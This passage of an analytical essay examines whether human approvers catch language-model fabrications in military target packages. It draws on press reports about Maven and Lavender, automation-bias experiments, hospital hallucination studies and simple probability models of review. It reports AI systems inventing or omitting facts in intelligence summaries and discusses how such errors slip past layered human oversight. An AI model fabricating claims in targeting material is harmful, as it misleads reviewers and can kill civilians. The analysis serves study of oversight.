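An omission can be harder to discover. Suppose a second report, from April, says that a clinic has moved into the building. If the analyst's summary leaves this out and the folder cites only the March report, later reviewers will find nothing in the folder that points them to the April one. For buildings and other facilities, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also require a statement in the folder when nothing of concern lies within the Level 1 collateral effects radius, a set distance from the target. To check that statement, a reviewer has to search all the images and reports, as with the breathlessness in Mrs K.'s summary.

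### Language models that process reports

Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command uses it. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, documents and other data on one map. Computer-vision models recognise objects in images and mark possible targets. A user can then select a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen.

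Maven also has tools based on language models. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's information. Either could presumably summarise intelligence reports. CSIS bases its description of the tools on unpublished Palantir documentation, and doesn't report that staff use them to write target folders or briefs.

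Official figures suggest that Maven handles far more text than people could read. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) say the military uses it to process about six million pages a day for intelligence and operations. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need eight hours to read one day's pages. "Process" could mean translating, searching, sorting or summarising, and some of the work may not involve language models.

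People did use language models heavily during the Iran campaign. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens in a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and 20 billion come to very roughly 15 billion words, enough to read six million 500-word pages five times. The figure doesn't show how much of this work concerned targets.

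Language models may also contribute to legal advice. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Pentagon AI chief Stanley (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that AI agents on GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform, provide real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley didn't say whether military lawyers rely on them when reviewing strikes.

The model behind Maven's tools appears to have changed during 2026. Anthropic's Claude powered them at first, but the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic after a contract dispute, and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced it. A new model may make different errors from the ones reviewers have learned to expect. In a March memo, the Pentagon promised rigorous testing of Maven and clear accountability for its performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). A published fabrication rate for summaries of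 intelligence reports would help outsiders estimate how many errors reviewers have to catch.

### Language models that help find targets

Nominating a target is a judgement that may draw on many sources, so it is more like rating a mammogram than summarising a report. Most public information about the use of language models to nominate targets comes from the press.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, so both claims may come from that official. Neither account explains how much of the increase comes from faster reading and how much from suggesting targets.

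Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from computer-vision systems, find patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. A model used this way could influence which targets staff nominate. A fabricated pattern would be harder to disprove than an invented sentence in a summary, because the reviewer would have to examine the underlying detections.

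Manson also describes an army targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He had little information about why the system had chosen them. This is one person's experience, and nobody reports how many of the suggestions were wrong.

Maven could also make checking easier. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, so a reviewer may be able to reach the original data without switching systems. Drew Cukor, who founded the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did the gathering, the military could use the time saved to check each target more thoroughly or to process more targets.

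At least some of the gain has gone into using fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Each person in the smaller cell has far more material to cover and fewer colleagues who might remember what an original report said.

### How long US approvers take

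The US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS, and more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, according to the officials cited by Terrill. By mid-May, Stanley put the total at more than 13,000. If one person had approved the first 1,000 individually without a break, they would have had about 86 seconds for each.

The actual time could have been much longer or shorter. Several commanders may have shared the work, and staff may have prepared and validated many of the targets before the war. A commander who approves a list may spend ten minutes on one difficult target and almost no time on the others.

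Stanley wrote that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere in the same statement, that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably describe different parts of the process. Neither measures how long an approver spends reading, since a commander could still have an hour to consider a target that software found in seconds.

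### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known figure for review time comes from *‘Lavender’*, +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation of Israeli targeting in the Gaza war. It describes a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. *‘Lavender’* also reports that the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence early in the war.

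Twenty seconds is less than half the 45 seconds assumed earlier for checking a single claim. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

The reported check would also have missed most of the errors that mattered. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* quotes the investigation as saying that the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Confirming that a target is male can expose an error only if the target is a woman, so a man with no connection to a militant group would pass however carefully the officer checked.

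The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes their reply, which describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also say that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the IDF's own restrictions, the Washington Times (2024) reports. Fortune (2024) says it could not verify the claims of the investigation's unnamed sources.

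The two sides disagree about what Lavender was, but their accounts of the review could both be partly true, because the IDF describe what analysts are supposed to do and the sources describe what officers did. An officer could comply with an order to examine each target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of which files officers opened, and for how long, would help show how thorough the reviews were. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue would probably all contribute to such short reviews.

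+972 reports that Lavender marked people, and Common Dreams explains that a separate system called the Gospel marked buildings. Neither account describes Lavender as a tool for summarising text. The 20 seconds is therefore a reported time for approving a machine's nomination. It may indicate how quickly approvers work under wartime pressure, but it isn't evidence of how often they would catch a fabrication in a written summary.

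## What do the experiments predict for that approver?

The experiments closest to an approver's work use pictures and recommendations, not written summaries. They measure how readily people, including soldiers, follow a machine's advice to change an answer or approve a strike. Predicting how often an approver would catch a fabrication in text requires combining these experiments with results from hospitals and law, and allowing for differences between an approver's job and a clinician's.

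### A simulated drone strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

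| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Guessing would have produced 50%, so the robot's objections removed most or all of the benefit of what participants had remembered. The objections had this effect even though the robot had told participants it could make mistakes. Participants also seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers had shown them images of children and of the damage a drone strike does, and Holbrook told Scientific American that participants "were really trying".

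Still, deferring to the robot was reasonable given what participants knew. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. In the second experiment, they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. They couldn't check their answers because the symbol was no longer visible, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Deferring led to errors because the robot's answers were random.

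An approver who has only a brief is in a similar position, unlike one who can open the original report. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and recommend repeating the work with people who have relevant expertise.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to a real military job. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

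Participants changed their answer after AI advice 23% of the time. The rate was highest among people with a little background in AI (about 25%), compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. The advice was right as often as it was wrong, so these figures measure reliance on advice, good or bad, rather than automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had little reason to prefer their own answer.

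Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier sample. The study used only the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

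Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. These figures still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer, so had nothing to change. If participants' first answers were right as often as in practice (77% for cadets, 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

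The cadets' military training may have protected them, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they may also have been better at recognising the aircraft. The adjustment for practice scores should account for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust a bigger problem than undue trust. The 45% figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer wasn't rejecting the advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 520 trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

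### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The largest experiment with military personnel found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting tool. They showed an aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is evidently the same research, which he carried out with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, and more detailed information closed the gap.

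This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch errors. Soldiers who approve fewer AI-recommended strikes may just be applying a stricter standard, which would stop some justified strikes as well as some bad ones. To find out whether soldiers could tell them apart, the researchers would have had to make some of the information false and compare approval rates. The effect of extra detail could also be a risk when a language model writes the explanation, because the model may have fabricated the reassuring details.

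Other military experiments suggest that the situation matters more than whether the adviser is a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians'. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment could not test whether cadets catch an adviser's errors.

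In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found that AI labels on a screen had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in simple simulated scenes, where people trusted their own eyes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI, but did not examine whether they notice its mistakes.

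### From pictures to text

The radiologists rating mammograms and the people judging blurred aircraft had no source to consult. Fabrications in text should therefore be easier to catch, if the reviewer opens the source.

Fabrications in text are also harder to notice. In the drone and aircraft experiments, participants answered before learning that the adviser disagreed, so they always knew when there was a conflict to think about. An approver who reads in a brief that guards staff a building at night has usually formed no view on the matter, so they have no answer of their own to defend and no sign of a conflict. The reversal rates from these experiments are therefore not estimates of how many fabrications an approver would miss.

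### How an approver's position differs from a clinician's

The hospital studies are the best available source of detection rates for text, although their usable figures range from about a third to about nine in ten. The table lists the differences between an approver's position and that of a doctor reviewing an AI-written note, and whether each should raise or lower the detection rate.

| | Clinician | Approver | Expected effect on the approver's detection | Evidence |
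|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sources | Can usually open the patient's record | Usually sees a brief and asks staff for the reports | Lower | Moderate |
| Knowledge of the case | Has often met the patient | Usually knows the target only from the file | Lower | Moderate |
| Time | Often minutes for each note | Anything from hours to, reportedly, seconds | Lower when time is short | Strong for the number of claims checked, mixed for deference |
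| Number of claims | Roughly 36 in one set of clinical summaries | Unknown for one brief, but a list can contain many briefs | Lower for long lists | Follows from arithmetic, untested on approvers |
| Rarity of errors | One fabrication in 50 drafts in two evaluations | Unknown | Lower if errors are rarer | Strong for visual search, weak for reading |
| Stakes | Harm to a patient | Deaths, including of civilians | Probably higher | Weak |
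| Accountability | Signs the note and may see the patient again | Answers for the strike but may never learn of an error | Unclear | Weak |

Access to sources probably matters most, because without them skill and experience do little to expose a plausible fabrication. The evidence for this is only moderate. It comes mainly from individual cases, such as the doctor who found the understated heart-valve disease in a cardiology note, rather than from an experiment that gave some professionals the source and withheld it from others.

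The approver may also lack the Seoul physicians' advantage of already knowing the case. An officer who has followed a target for weeks might have a similar advantage, but one who first sees the target on a list of 50 does not.

Early reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use instead reflected how much uncertainty commanders accepted. If so, slower approvals wouldn't necessarily have prevented the errors, because a commander could read every page and still approve a target on a 70% chance that the intelligence was right.

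The main reason to expect an approver to do better than a clinician is that the stakes are higher. The Israeli participants were particularly wary of AI when many civilians might die, and people in the drone simulation were less willing to reverse an answer that spared a target than one that condemned it. Both results suggest that people are cautious about killing, but not that they are better at finding errors. The drone simulation doesn't show whether high stakes help, because the researchers didn't run a low-stakes version.

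Real accidents show that high stakes don't guarantee good judgement about a machine. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the Patriot missile system's automatic identification was faulty and the system was routinely left on its automated settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

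Accountability could make an approver more careful, but the threat of punishment hasn't stopped some lawyers from citing invented cases again. Accountability also works best when mistakes are discovered. A judge can look up a citation, but the evidence that a building was a clinic may lie under the rubble, and outsiders may not have access to the file. The psychologist Sophie Nightingale made a similar point about AI users in general, telling Scientific American that people who never find out the truth have no reason to question the tool.

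The better-supported differences suggest that an approver working alone from a brief would catch fewer fabrications than a clinician does, but how many fewer is unknown.

### How many fabrications survive review

Consider hypothetical target packages that each contain 40 claims, where a language model has a 1.5% chance of fabricating each claim, independently of the others. This rate is based on a medical study. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) in AI-written notes of medical consultations contained a hallucination.

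A package has no fabrications only if all 40 claims are sound, and the chance of this is 0.985⁴⁰, or about 55%. The other 45% contain at least one. If a reviewer catches and removes a share D of the fabrications, the formula becomes:

share of packages with a surviving fabrication = 1 − (1 − 0.015 × (1 − D))⁴⁰

| Review | Share of fabrications caught | Packages with a surviving fabrication |
|---|---|---|
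| None | 0% | 45% |
| Seven random claims checked perfectly, the rest accepted | 17.5% | 39% |
| Reviewer who catches half | 50% | 26% |
| Reviewer who catches five in six | 83% | 10% |

Half is a round number within the range the hospital studies found. Five in six is the Seoul result, which is based on a single fabrication. Even the better reviewer leaves a fabrication in one of every 10 packages. Review by someone with time to check only seven claims is hardly better than no review.

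Many of those fabrications would be harmless. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations in their notes to be major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. If the same share of fabrications in target packages could affect the decision, about 23% of packages would contain an important one before review. That would fall to 12% if the reviewer catches half of the fabrications, and to 4% if the reviewer catches five in six.

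The result depends heavily on the fabrication rate, which nobody outside the military knows for intelligence summaries. In the evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned earlier, about 0.06% of claims were fabricated. At that rate, only about 2% of packages would contain a fabrication before review. The rate can also change sharply depending on how people set up the same tool. Asgari and colleagues compared several set-ups on the same 25 consultations, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 when they added a step that broke the conversation into separate facts. Improving the set-up could therefore remove more fabrications than finding a better reviewer.

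Fabrications may also cluster, for instance when a model makes an error about one report and repeats it in several claims. The same number of fabrications would then affect fewer packages, but an affected package might contain several that seem to confirm one another.

The number of packages matters as much as the percentage. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day. He worries that armies will destroy far more without breaking the law, but the contrast also applies to errors. If a reviewer catches five in six, about 10 of the 100 packages would still contain a fabrication. At 50 packages a day, about 1,700 a year would still contain one.

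### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

An obvious remedy is to have two people review each package. If each catches half of the fabrications and their misses are independent, both miss a given fabrication 25% of the time, so together they catch 75%. But if one reviewer's misses tend to be the other's misses too, they catch fewer. For two reviewers who each miss a share m of fabrications, with a correlation r between their misses, the share that both miss is:

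m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m and r both at 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a fabrication is 0.25 + 0.125, or 37.5%, so the pair catches 62.5%. In the illustration above, a second reviewer would reduce the share of packages with a surviving fabrication from 26% to 14% if the misses were independent, but only to 20% with this correlation.

Two reviewers can miss the same fabrications without talking to each other, because they read the same summary. Suppose half of the fabrications look odd and each reviewer catches 85% of them, while the other half look plausible and each reviewer catches 15%. Each reviewer catches half overall. Both will miss about 2% of the odd ones (0.15 × 0.15) and 72% of the plausible ones (0.85 × 0.85), which averages to 37%. The correlation of 0.5 comes almost entirely from the text, because the plausible fabrications are hard for both reviewers to catch.

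Adding reviewers raises the catch rate slowly. Five reviewers would catch nearly all of the odd fabrications but only 56% of the plausible ones, or 78% overall. If their misses were independent, they would catch 97% overall. They might do worse in practice, because a reviewer who sees four signatures on a package may feel little need to check it.

Reviewers in research studies can miss fabrications too. Asgari and colleagues had two clinicians read every sentence and a senior clinician settle their disagreements. A hallucination that both clinicians missed would not have reached the senior clinician, so the true hallucination rate may be higher than the reported 1.47%.

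Giving the second reviewer something different to read would reduce the correlation. An officer who reads the original reports and writes down what they establish, before seeing the summary, will notice claims that the reports don't support. The order matters. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the IDF aims for a "complete match" between the recommendations of the Gospel, its system for suggesting targets, and those of a human analyst. A match is valuable confirmation if the analyst works from the intelligence without seeing the Gospel's recommendation. But media accounts of analysts merely confirming targets suggest that they see the recommendation first, in which case a match may show only that they agreed with it.

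### The case that military review does better

A doctor usually reviews a note alone, but a planned US target can go through several reviews before it reaches the commander. Vetting is the closest of these to an adversarial check. The intelligence agencies can draw on their own reports, so they should be less likely to miss the same fabrications as the staff who wrote the folder. If three stages each independently caught half of the fabrications, together they would catch 87.5%.

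The law also requires checking. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to take precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. Doctors have professional duties too, but few make decisions that are specifically governed by a treaty. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, though its own targeting procedures include validation and legal review. The West Point and Israeli results also suggest that military personnel may be less inclined than the public to accept a machine's advice.

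To make this case, an armed force would have to show that its stages are independent in practice. Three reviewers who all read the same folder would catch about 69% of its fabrications instead of 87.5%, if those fabrications are the mixture of odd and plausible ones described above. The force would also need at least one check against the original reports after the last document that a language model helped write, and that document may be written after vetting.

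The most convincing evidence would come from planting fabrications in copies of old packages, some in the analyst's summary, some in the folder and some in the brief. Staff would process them at normal speed, and researchers would count the fabrications each stage caught and the sound statements it rejected. A legal duty to verify gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't show whether they do or what they find.

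### The case that military review does worse

Several stages of review can add to the approver's disadvantages. An approver may assume that an earlier stage has checked the facts, even if none has, and has no reason to stop assuming this if they never hear that a strike went wrong.

The approver also cannot catch some errors. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI-supported workflows can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make. Omitting the April report about a clinic would have this effect, however carefully the commander read the brief. The article blames institutions that value speed and volume over deliberation more than it blames the software.

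This argument needs better evidence than short review times. Twenty seconds could be enough to approve a target that several people have properly checked against the reports, while an hour would be too little if nobody had checked it. Supporters of the argument would have to show that fabrications regularly get past the earlier stages to the approver, and that approvers catch a smaller share of them than clinicians do of similar fabrications in their own work. Logs of who opened which reports would help with the first point, but they would need to plant fabrications to test the second.
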